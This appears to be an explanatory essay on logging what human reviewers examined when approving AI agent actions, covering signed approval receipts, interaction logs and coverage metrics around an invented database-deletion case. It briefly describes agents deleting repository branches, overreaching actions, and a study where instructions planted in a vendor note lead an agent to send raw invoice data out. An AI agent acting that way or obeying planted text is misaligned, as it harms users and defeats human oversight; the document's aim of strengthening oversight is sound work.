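# Recording what human reviewers examined when they approve AI agent actions

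## What an approval entry says and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending payments, rather than only answering questions. Software around the model gives it tools (a command line, a database, an email account) and carries out its calls to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition. Programs that only complete a line of code as the programmer types are not agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) excluded such programs when they interviewed 17 developers about supervising agents.

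Many agents ask a person for approval before they act, because their actions can do damage. The software may then log the person's decision. A bare approval is a log entry that gives only the approver, the time, the action and the decision. It is decent evidence that somebody agreed but poor evidence that they examined anything, because the entry looks the same whether the reviewer studied the request for twenty minutes or approved it without reading it.

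### Where people approve

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Formal approval or rejection tends to come at one of three points.

The smallest unit of approval is a single command. Partway through a task, the agent shows a permission prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse one action before it runs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that this is an odd judgement, because the developer has to predict the effects of something that has not happened yet and may never leave a trace in the finished code. A person can also approve a plan, in which the agent describes in ordinary language what it intends to do, or approve finished work. For a coding agent, finished work is usually a pull request, a proposal to merge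 a change into a shared codebase. In the running example in *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer of a pull request can see the line-by-line changes, the test output, the results of automatic code analysis and the project's own policies.

Reviewers see different things at each of these positions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. A record of human approval therefore means little unless the reader knows what the reviewer approved.

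### An invented example

The following case is invented. An online shop asks an agent to clean up its customer database. The agent writes a filter that selects every account with no login for two years, finds 12,480 of them, and asks for permission to delete them. The filter is wrong. It lacks a condition to leave out customers who are still waiting for a refund, and 312 of the 12,480 accounts have refunds pending. A reviewer approves after nine seconds. The log gains this entry:

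```
time:      2026-11-17 14:32:09
approver:  reviewer@shop.example
action:    delete_accounts (12,480 records)
decision:  approve
```

The case is plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, or tried to change the structure of a live database.

Every line of the entry is true, and a person trying to work out what went wrong would still not know:

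- whether the screen showed the filter itself or only a summary such as "delete inactive accounts"
- whether the reviewer opened the filter, or a sample of the accounts
- whether anyone asked about refunds, and what the agent answered
- whether the agent then deleted the same 12,480 accounts that the reviewer had in front of them
- how long the reviewer took, since the entry has the time of the decision and not the time of the request.

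Bindschaedler and colleagues explain why the question about the deleted accounts matters more with agents than it used to. The person who approved a merge on GitHub, the code-hosting service, typically held the login that authorised it, so approval and action went together. An agent may hold the login itself while the human reviews the change somewhere else. An entry such as "Alice approved" then does not identify which version of the work, which sequence of steps or which policy her approval covered.

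Approval entries in real products are not much fuller than the invented one. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the documentation for exporting logs from the coding agent Claude Code, describes an event with the time, the tool's name, a value of "accept" or "reject", the source of the decision, and attributes identifying the user and session. The event includes the command's text only if someone turns on extra detail. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists nearly the same fields for another of its agents, Cowork. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes an event for its coding agent Codex that holds the decision and whether it came from the user or from the settings. Guidance doesn't call for much more. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard that calls for the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. Many teams record less than this. Only 20% of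 the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing agent actions at all.

The "source" field shows whether a person answered a prompt on that occasion. If a developer has told Claude Code to stop asking about some kind of command, later commands of that kind normally appear with the source "config", and the event does not show which setting allowed them. Claude Code also has an optional trace, off by default, that times the wait for a permission decision. The trace would record the nine-second wait, but the reviewer could have spent eight of those seconds in another window.

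### Five things a record might show

"What the reviewer examined" can mean several things, which software records in different ways or not at all. The table lists them separately, with entries that a fuller log of the deletion could have included.

| What the record shows | Possible entry for the deletion | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| What the interface displayed | A summary and the count of 12,480, with the filter behind a link | The reviewer read none of it |
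| What the reviewer opened | The reviewer followed the link and kept the filter on screen for six seconds | The reviewer was reading a message on a phone |
| What the reviewer looked at | The reviewer's eyes rested on the filter for two seconds | The reviewer did not notice the missing condition |
| What the reviewer tested or questioned | The reviewer recounted the accounts and got 12,480 again | The recount could not have revealed the problem |
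| What the reviewer changed | The reviewer altered the cut-off from two years to three | Accounts with refunds pending were still on the list |

A display record, which is a stored copy or verifiable fingerprint of exactly what the interface showed, covers the top row. An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what a person opened, scrolled, clicked, typed or ran. It can cover what the reviewer opened and much of what they tested or changed. Recording what the reviewer looked at requires a gaze record from an eye tracker, which shows where on the screen they looked and for how long.

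The recount in the table is real work, but it is useless because the count is 12,480 whether or not the filter is right. Searching the list for pending refunds is a diagnostic check, meaning one whose result would be different if the action were wrong. The search should return nothing, but it returns 312 results. A log that records only "reviewer ran a query" doesn't distinguish the recount from the search.

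None of the five is the same as understanding the request, which would require grasping that the deletion includes people to whom the shop owes money. Looking is an especially weak stand-in for understanding here because the mistake is a condition missing from the filter, so it doesn't appear anywhere on the screen. Conversely, a reviewer who built the database, or who had discussed the job with a colleague that morning, might judge the request well in nine seconds and leave almost no trace.

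### How often people say yes

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for a whole programming language, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. 62% of users had either switched prompts off in at least one session or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. With settings like these, the agent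 in the example could have deleted the accounts from a script without asking a reviewer.

Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate alone is not enough to establish that users click through by reflex. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many do, and it may be right. But suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are for something the user would not want. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve 99%, while a reviewer who never reads anything would approve 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 requests. At that same rate, the refusals could include all 10 bad requests, or they could be random, in which case an average of 9.7 of the 10 would go through.

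The frequency of bad requests is hard to estimate. In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. The company's own model classified the calls, which came from customers' software in general, not from Claude Code prompts. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher among those prompts, because Claude Code allows plain file reads and searches without asking. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands.

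The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but it also has an innocent explanation. People can turn down a plan because they would rather do the job another way, without having found a mistake in it.

Better evidence of carelessness comes from studies where the researcher knows which requests were bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in a simulated day of agent actions approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, depending on their permission system. The result was worse in an Anthropic experiment, where most of 1,053 paid testers approved a planted dangerous command.

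Developers leave the same bare approval in the log whether they read a request carefully, skim it or approve it by default. When Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked practitioners how they handle permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be more careful when approving actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Wu and colleagues add that approving without close review can be perfectly reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action.

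Some oversight leaves no approval entry. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new Claude Code users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

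Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most approval prompts by default on several Claude Code plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If people follow that advice, they will approve fewer actions, but those actions will matter more, which makes a four-line entry harder to justify.

### Who would use a fuller record

Someone investigating the deletion would want to know whether the interface hid the filter or the reviewer ignored it, because the two problems need different fixes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* makes the related complaint that ordinary security logs mostly cover what happened and leave defenders to work out why. An auditor cares less about this one deletion than about whether the approval step catches anything over thousands of requests. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that such readers need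 separate views of the record, and that the record should hold no more than they need, to protect privacy.

A record of what reviewers examined is perhaps most useful to the designer of the approval prompt. If nobody follows the link to the filter, the filter should be on the first screen. A manager could learn from the record that one person is answering 400 prompts a day, but could also use the same numbers to rank staff, which is one reason reviewers may not welcome being recorded.

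Reviewers could benefit from a display record, since it could clear someone whose screen never showed the filter. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried that they would have to answer for code that they only partly understood or had stopped thinking of as their own. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of practitioners want persistent information or audit logs, but these practitioners wanted a record of the agent's activity and might not accept a record of their own reading.

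There are four main views on what to record. The first is that the log should hold a signed approval tied to exactly what the reviewer saw. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), for example, lists "information presented" among the things a record of a human decision should include. The second is that the log should also show what the reviewer opened and looked at. The third is that reading leaves little useful evidence, so the log should concentrate on the questions the reviewer asked, the checks they ran and the changes they made. The fourth is that an organisation should stop trying to reconstruct individual reviews, and should instead insert known errors among the real requests and count how many of them its reviewers catch.

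## The case for a signed approval tied to what was shown

In the invented example, somebody has to answer to the 312 customers who had refunds pending when their accounts were deleted. The case for a signed approval starts from that need. An organisation gives a named person the authority to allow or refuse an action, and by signing, that person accepts responsibility for the result. Contracts work in much the same way, since courts in many countries generally hold adults to a document they signed, whether or not they read it.

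The record also takes up almost no storage, since it needs only one signature per decision. Each signature is either valid or invalid, so two auditors should reach the same answer, and neither has to guess what the reviewer was thinking from scrolling or eye movements. The format for signed records of agents' work in *Agentic process evidence* has similar priorities, since it requires a field for the accountable owner and makes the field for reviewers optional.

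Schrock (2026) points out in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* that a bare approval is typically a click recorded in a database that the operator of the approval system can edit. The click also doesn't show what the person agreed to. For a stronger approval, the reviewer signs with their own key, and the signature covers both the exact action and a record of what the screen displayed.

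### How the signing works

The method needs two standard tools, a hash function and a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, any edit gives a different one, and constructing a second file that matches should be infeasible. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The reviewer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

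Schrock's document sets out the procedure in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It comes from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and is not itself a standard. Applied to the deletion, the procedure would go like this:

1. The approval software writes the action down as structured data: the operation, the database, the filter, the accounts and the agent that is asking. It puts the data into a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and hashes it.
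2. The reviewer's signing program builds a readable screen from that same data, and not from a separate description. It hashes the screen too. Schrock makes this second hash optional unless the organisation's policy demands it.
3. The software puts both hashes into a short document, along with a fingerprint of the policy in force, the reviewer's identifier, a random number that is good for one use, and an expiry time (15 minutes later in Schrock's example). It then hashes the document.
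4. To approve, the reviewer signs this last hash with a key on their own device, which they unlock with a PIN or a fingerprint. To refuse, they sign it with the decision marked "denied".
5. Before deleting anything, the database service recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, the expiry time and the one-time number. If any of them is wrong, it does not run the deletion.

For an approval, the core of it fits in four lines, where H is the hash function:

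```
a = H(delete these 12,480 accounts, selected by this filter)
d = H(the screen shown to the reviewer)
c = H(a, d, policy, reviewer, one-time number, expiry)
s = Sign(reviewer's private key, c)
```

Because c depends on both a and d, nobody can later replace the list of accounts or the screen without invalidating the signature.

The shop still has to decide what counts as the action. If the software hashes only the filter, and the agent runs the filter again after the approval, the results may include customers who have passed the two-year mark in the meantime. Hashing the list of account numbers as well prevents this.

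A year later, an auditor would recompute the hashes of the stored action and screen and compare them with those in the signed document. The auditor would check the signature against the reviewer's public key, and check in the organisation's directory that the key belonged to that reviewer when the document was signed. If the software always draws the same screen from the same data, the auditor can also redraw it and see whether the stored copy was faithful. Finally, the auditor would compare the approved list with the database's record of deletions, because a signature on a request does not prove that anyone carried it out. All of this depends on the shop keeping the originals or being able to regenerate them, because nobody can reconstruct a screen from its hash.

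In the deletion case, these checks would establish whether the screen showed the filter and whether the agent deleted the accounts on the approved list. The nine seconds would also be visible, since Schrock's format records the times of the request and the signature. A reviewer whose screen showed the full filter would have a weaker defence than one who saw only a summary.

### Who holds the key

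The signature is good evidence of the reviewer's approval only if the reviewer controls the key. Schrock allows for older systems in which the operator of the approval service signs on the reviewer's behalf, but advises treating the result as a statement by the operator, not as the reviewer's signature. An operator that controls the directory of keys can also cheat less obviously, by registering its own key under the reviewer's name, so Schrock wants the organisation to control the directory.

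Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor cannot soundly conclude that a person approved an action if the only evidence is a log entry that the agent's own software wrote. The software could write the same entry whether or not anyone approved the action, so the log would be identical in both cases.

Zhao constructs a case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the mail gateway records the delivery. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, but the server's complete log holds no such permission. The chat confirmation shows that something happened under the user's account, but it is not the required permission, so this one email is enough to contradict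 the firm's claim.

*Approval cards v2*, Bernstein's documentation for a tool that asks a person to decide on risky agent actions, describes a lighter arrangement. Each card shows the action, a hash of its arguments, the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the possible damage, instructions for undoing the action, and a deadline. The software hashes the whole card, and the decision must repeat that hash. If the card has changed or the deadline has passed, the software refuses the approval and logs the refusal. An offline command later reruns the checks. Because the software keeps this log itself, the card is good evidence of what the reviewer was told but weaker evidence of who answered.

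Including the agent's reason can falsely reassure a reviewer, but it also helps an investigator. "Remove inactive accounts" would have accurately described the agent's aim and reassured the reviewer. But an investigator would at least know that the reviewer had read, or could have read, that sentence rather than a warning about refunds.

### What current texts require

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a community-written list of testable security requirements at three levels, and it recommends at least the second for most production systems. An April 2026 draft of its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires software at the first level to block privileged or irreversible actions, including destructive deletions, until a person explicitly approves them. At the second level, the approval request must show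 the action's complete parameters "without truncation or transformation", and the software must cryptographically bind the approval to those parameters, accept it only once and reject it after a deadline. The audit log must contain enough to reconstruct who or what acted, which user started the task, the parameters, any approvals and the outcome. The released version 1.0 numbers its requirements differently but still covers human approval for high-impact actions, according to the assurance firm LRQA.

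The draft chapter thus calls for a good screen but not for keeping a copy of it. Its completeness rule is also harder to follow than it sounds. Taken literally, it might require showing the shop's reviewer 12,480 account numbers, which wouldn't help the reviewer even though a display record of that screen would look complete.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* comes closer to requiring a record of what the reviewer was shown. It recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of both the notification and the response. It also recommends storing the full context of the decision, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, before notifying the reviewer. This preserves the information that was available, but the reviewer's screen might have shown only part of it.

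The IETF's draft on agent identity, known as AIMS, grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which an IETF working group adopted. As Zhao reports, the September 2026 version requires tamper-evident audit records, in which later changes are detectable. It also states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", so the software has to tie them to a permission from the authorisation server. However, the draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore have every required field and still not identify which accounts the shop's reviewer agreed to delete. The draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

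The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses create legal duties, but they cover only some AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limitations, intervene, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs.

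None of these duties applies yet. Zhao reports that, under an amending regulation of July 2026, Articles 12 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Article 26 is in the same chapter and presumably follows the same timetable. An agent that tidies a shop's customer database would probably not count as high-risk.

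### Recording an approval and showing oversight

A company could satisfy Article 12 and still have little evidence that it complied with Article 14. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) counts a record as answering a factual question if a single procedure can get the right answer from the record in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two possible histories would leave the same record but have different answers.

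The shop's four-line entry would be the same whether or not the screen showed the filter that the agent ran, so a reader cannot tell from the entry which happened. Janssen's own example is whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it, but an ordinary log shows only that the action ran. Making the log tamper-evident doesn't add the missing facts.

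Janssen concludes that to support findings of this kind, a record must connect each event to the relevant legal category, for instance by identifying an entry as a decision by someone with authority to refuse. It must also include the relation that determines the answer, such as which approval covered which action. The signed approval meets both requirements fairly well, at least for narrow questions, because the directory can record the reviewer's role and the hashes link the person to the action and the screen.

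This is close to being true by definition. Janssen argues only that the two features are necessary, since a record can have both and still be incomplete or dishonest, and does not claim that the Act demands any particular format. A planned experiment would give expert panels three kinds of record and count how many questions they resolve correctly, but it has no results yet. Evidence from outside the log can also fill some gaps. If the shop kept the request and the old version of its interface, it might be able to rebuild the screen. It is still unclear which facts regulators will expect companies to establish under Article 14.

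Users of Futurium, a discussion site hosted by the European Commission, have raised the same problem. In the opening post of *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user describes a hypothetical clinician who overrides an AI recommendation, and asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician saw and how much confidence the system reported. Royce Priem replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so software has to capture them then. These are users' opinions, not the Commission's position, but Priem's point is a good practical reason to store the screen at the time instead of planning to reconstruct it.

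### How much the display matters

What a screen shows can greatly affect what people approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), using requests that could look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

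The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps in time order. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction, stated in a sentence or two what the action would do given the earlier steps, and linked to the supporting events.

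| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

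Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth interface than with the third, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on how several steps were connected, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The groups were small and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, so the general trend down the table is better supported than the advantage of the last row.

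A record of the approval alone would have looked the same in all four groups, yet people approved unsafe requests more than twice as often with the short description as with the last interface. Anyone judging how much weight to give an approval needs to know which interface the reviewer had.

For the shop, a screen of the fourth kind might have shown "312 of these accounts have refunds pending", which would have made the nine-second approval much less likely. But the software would have had to find that fact first. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor that supplies such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses one, the reviewer sees no statement of the problem, and the display record will accurately show a screen that looked reassuring.

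A screen can also misrepresent the action being approved. In February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign the transaction, and the attackers had tampered with the wallet software's web interface so that the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The transaction they actually approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. Because the signatures were valid, a log of who approved what and when would have shown authorized people following the correct procedure.

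Schrock's rule that the signing program must build the screen from the action itself addresses this kind of mismatch. It works only if nobody has tampered with the program, because a tampered program could draw one screen, hash another, and produce a display record that passes every check. Schrock acknowledges that a verified display record does not prove that the text appeared on the screen or that nobody had compromised the device. A second device that decodes the transaction independently and shows it to the signer would be a better defence, provided that its screen is clear enough to read and the signer compares the two screens. It would also be a better source for the display record, which could then clear signers whose main screen had shown them false information.

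### The problem of the unread screen

The main objection is that even a perfect display record shows only what the reviewer could have read. Schrock states that the receipt does not establish comprehension, and Zhao lists the approver's understanding among the things that can't be determined even with every record present. In the study of 80 reviewers, participants with the full log had all the facts they needed on the screen and still approved 39 of the 120 unsafe requests, and the display record for each of those approvals could have been flawless.

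Defenders of signed approvals can reply that this is enough to make the reviewer responsible. The shop gave the reviewer authority to refuse, a readable screen and as much time as they wanted. If the reviewer chose not to read, that choice was part of the decision they signed for, just as a driver who pulls out without looking is no less responsible than one who looks and misjudges the gap. Requiring proof of reading could even give reviewers a reason not to open the filter, if they could escape blame by showing that they never had.

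The reply is persuasive about who should answer for the deletion. But it gives the shop no reason to think that the next reviewer will catch the next bad filter, and customers may care more about that. It also depends on the reviewer having had a fair chance to read what was shown. AWS warns that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. If a manager routes 400 requests a day to one employee, who signs them all, the manager bears a good part of the responsibility.

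## The case for logging what the reviewer opened and looked at

A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the filter before approving the deletion. The approval software could easily have recorded this, since it already has to respond to the click that opens the filter. On the second view, the log should keep events like that click, and perhaps also a record of the reviewer's eye movements.

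The main argument is that a record made at the time is better evidence of what a person did than their own account. If the shop asks the reviewer three weeks later whether they read the filter, the reviewer will answer from memory and will have a good reason to remember being careful. Researchers who study how doctors use electronic health records increasingly rely on logs for much the same reason. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 such studies and notes that surveys invite socially desirable answers, while direct observation is slow, expensive and biased in its own way. Observers also miss things. For *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers watched 101 clinic visits and noted when the doctor logged in and out in roughly three-quarters of them,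 while the log supplied the times for every visit.

An automatic log also asks nothing of the reviewer, unlike a checklist or a written justification.

Hospitals have used records like this for years. Rule and colleagues note that every certified health-record system must keep an audit log of who viewed, edited or printed any part of a patient's record. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* gives an example of a row in such a log, which shows that worker A selected the medications tab of patient 1's chart at 2:22:23. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, lawyers can use these rows in malpractice cases to help establish whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours after a colleague wrote it.

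The log is better evidence of what a reviewer did not read than of what they did. If it shows that nobody opened the filter, the reviewer did not read it on that screen, even if they sincerely remember doing so, though they might have seen it earlier on a colleague's screen. If it shows that the reviewer opened the filter, they may have read it, but the log does not show whether they understood it.

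### Recording the events

The software first needs a list of the evidence that matters to the decision. For the deletion, a sensible list might have five items: the summary with the count, the filter, the shop's rule on which accounts to keep, a sample of the accounts, and the instructions for restoring them. Each item gets an identifier, and a hash of its current content serves as its version number.

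The software then logs when each item enters or leaves the visible part of the window, when the reviewer expands or collapses it, when they switch to another window, and when they scroll, click or type. It can count keystrokes without storing what the person typed. In the invented example, the reviewer opened the filter over the summary, kept it there for six seconds, closed it and approved:

```
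seconds   event      item      version
0.0       shown      summary   a41c
2.5       opened     filter    7be0
8.5       closed     filter    7be0
9.0       approved   request   19d2
```

The version column matters because an agent can revise its work while a person is looking at it. If the agent changes the filter, the six seconds count only towards the old version.

The times come from the reviewer's own computer, which may have a faulty clock or altered software. *VERA* (2026), which describes a dashboard for assessing language-model deployments, includes a user study in which a timer in the participant's browser times each answer and the server's timestamps provide an independent check. The same check would let the shop notice if a browser reported six minutes of reading on a request that the server had sent nine seconds earlier.

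### Taking out idle time

An item can stay on screen after the reviewer has walked away. Active viewing time therefore counts only the time when the item was on screen and the reviewer seemed to be present. Calculating it requires a limit on how long the reviewer can be inactive before the software counts them as gone.

Suppose a second reviewer handles the same request more slowly, clicking at 0, 4, 20, 22, 62, 182 and 185 seconds. They read the filter without touching anything from 22 to 62 seconds, then fetch coffee until 182 seconds. They therefore spend 65 seconds on the review, but the estimate from the log depends on the rule for counting time between clicks. Two of the rules below come from the large health-record software vendors Epic and Cerner, and another uses a cap from *Activity Frames* (2026), which describes software for turning screen activity into a structured log.

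| Rule | Time credited |
|---|---|
| Count only gaps under 5 seconds (Epic) | 9 s |
| Count only gaps under 45 seconds (one of Cerner's tests) | 65 s |
| Count every gap, but at most 90 seconds of it (the cap in *Activity Frames*) | 155 s |
| Count only gaps under 5 minutes (some researchers) | 185 s |

Epic's rule credits this careful reviewer with nine seconds, the same time the first reviewer's entire approval took. Cerner's test happens to be right here, but it would have excluded the silent reading if it had lasted 50 seconds. If the reviewer had spent the two minutes reading instead of fetching coffee, the correct total would have been 185 seconds, with identical clicks.

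Recording the screen more often doesn't solve this. The software in *Activity Frames* captures a frame about every 30 seconds even when nobody touches the computer, so it would count the entire coffee break as long as the display stayed on. *Activity Frames* acknowledges that the cap cannot distinguish attention from presence.

Health-record researchers have not settled the matter either. In a review of 102 articles, Rule and colleagues found warnings in 17 that log measures may undercount use, for example by missing periods of reading without clicks. Only eight articles included any validation of their measures. The safest course is probably to keep the event times, state the rule beside any total, and give a range where different rules produce different totals. The choice of rule hardly matters for very quick approvals, because nine seconds is too short to include a break.

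### Computing coverage

Coverage is the share of decision-relevant items that were on screen long enough to read. The software adds up the active viewing time for each item, counts the items that meet a minimum reading time, and divides that count by the total number of decision-relevant items.

The minimum could be based on the item's length. The table applies an assumed reading speed of four words a second, which is close to the usual speed for silent reading of English prose, to the nine-second approval.

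| Item | Length | Minimum | Time on screen | Counts as covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and count | 12 words | 3 s | 3 s | Yes |
| Filter | 20 words | 5 s | 6 s | Yes |
| Rule on which accounts to keep | 40 words | 10 s | 0 s | No |
| Sample of 20 accounts | 120 words | 30 s | 0 s | No |
| Instructions for restoring accounts | 28 words | 7 s | 0 s | No |

Two of the five items pass, so coverage is 40%. Reading all five would take at least 55 seconds, so a nine-second approval could not reach full coverage.

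The coverage figure depends heavily on the minimum times and the items the designer chooses. People probably read a database filter more slowly than prose, and with a ten-second minimum for the filter, coverage falls to 20%. The choice of items has an even larger effect. If the designer had listed only the summary and the filter, the reviewer would have scored 100% while approving the wrong deletion.

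Even a good list may not include the error. The 312 accounts with refunds pending are 2.5% of the 12,480, so the chance that a random sample of 20 includes at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the reviewer had read all 20 rows, there would still have been a 60% chance that none had a pending refund. A sample of 100 raises the chance of including one to about 92%, but takes two and a half minutes to read.

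Putting everything on the list would not help, because experts don't look at everything. In *An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy*, the share of a digital slide that at least one pathologist visited ranged from 44% to 91% and averaged 66%. Medicine also has a precedent for starting with a short list. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* describes a cervical screening system that selects 22 areas of each slide for a specialist to review. If all 22 look normal, the specialist can finish the diagnosis, and if any looks abnormal, they review the whole slide. An approval screen could work similarly, with the reviewer searching the full list if any account in the sample looks odd.

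### How pathology viewers do it

Digital pathology probably has the closest working equivalent to this kind of log. A scanned slide is too large to read at once, so the pathologist moves around it and zooms in, and the viewing software can record the rectangle on screen, known as the viewport.

Walkowski, Lundin and colleagues (2014), in *Students' performance during practical examination on whole slide images*, recorded which parts of the slides 88 students viewed during a pathology exam. Each student answered 50 questions, each with its own slide. Whenever a student stopped moving the image and it had loaded, the viewing software sent the coordinates, the time, and the identity of the student and question to a central database. This produced about 74,000 records and required no special equipment.

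Walkowski and colleagues also calculated how much of each view the diagnostically important region took up, averaged by viewing time. They left out the first view of each slide because the viewer displayed it by default. The same rule makes sense for approvals, because the shop's summary appears whether or not the reviewer does anything. Without the summary, coverage of the deletion is one item out of four.

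Ghezloo, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns*, used viewport logs to find the parts of skin biopsies that pathologists had examined closely. They looked for places where a pathologist had zoomed in further than in the views immediately before and after, moved less than 100 pixels at a constant zoom, or kept the same view for more than two seconds. They excluded any view that lasted more than a minute because they assumed the pathologist had stopped working.

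Zoom matters because tissue that fills the screen at high magnification may be a speck at low magnification. The patent document *Field of view navigation tracking* describes an indicator of how much of a slide the user has viewed at each magnification. Similarly, the log for an agent's request should record whether a filter was shown in full or cut off after its first line.

Coverage can also be useful before the decision. In *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy*, Maira, Cooper and colleagues (2026) attached a camera to an ordinary microscope and built up a picture of everything the pathologist had viewed, with the magnification and viewing time. In one prostate case, the picture showed an area the pathologist had missed. The pathologist went back to examine it, and the diagnosis stayed the same. A single case can't show that such checks prevent errors,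 but the shop could easily copy the idea by alerting reviewers, before they approve, if they have not opened the sample of accounts.

### Viewed marks and Eyeball Time

Programmers have a simpler version. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains that a reviewer can mark each file as "Viewed", which collapses the file and advances a progress bar. If the file changes afterwards, GitHub removes the mark. GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* describes a similar checkbox.

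At first, these marks mostly helped reviewers keep their place. GitLab's *Mark changes to files as "reviewed" in merge requests* compared four competing tools while GitLab was planning its own version. Three of them, including GitHub, showed the marks only to the reviewer, and GitLab planned to keep them only in the reviewer's browser in its first version. The fourth, Reviewable, tracks which reviewers have marked each revision of each file as reviewed, and shows this to others. Its documentation warns that a mark doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer thinks the file is ready to merge.

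A mark that the reviewer ticks is still self-reported. The comparison also covers Gerrit, which marks a file automatically when someone opens it. That mark records what the reviewer did, but it is weak evidence that they examined the file, since opening it for half a second is enough.

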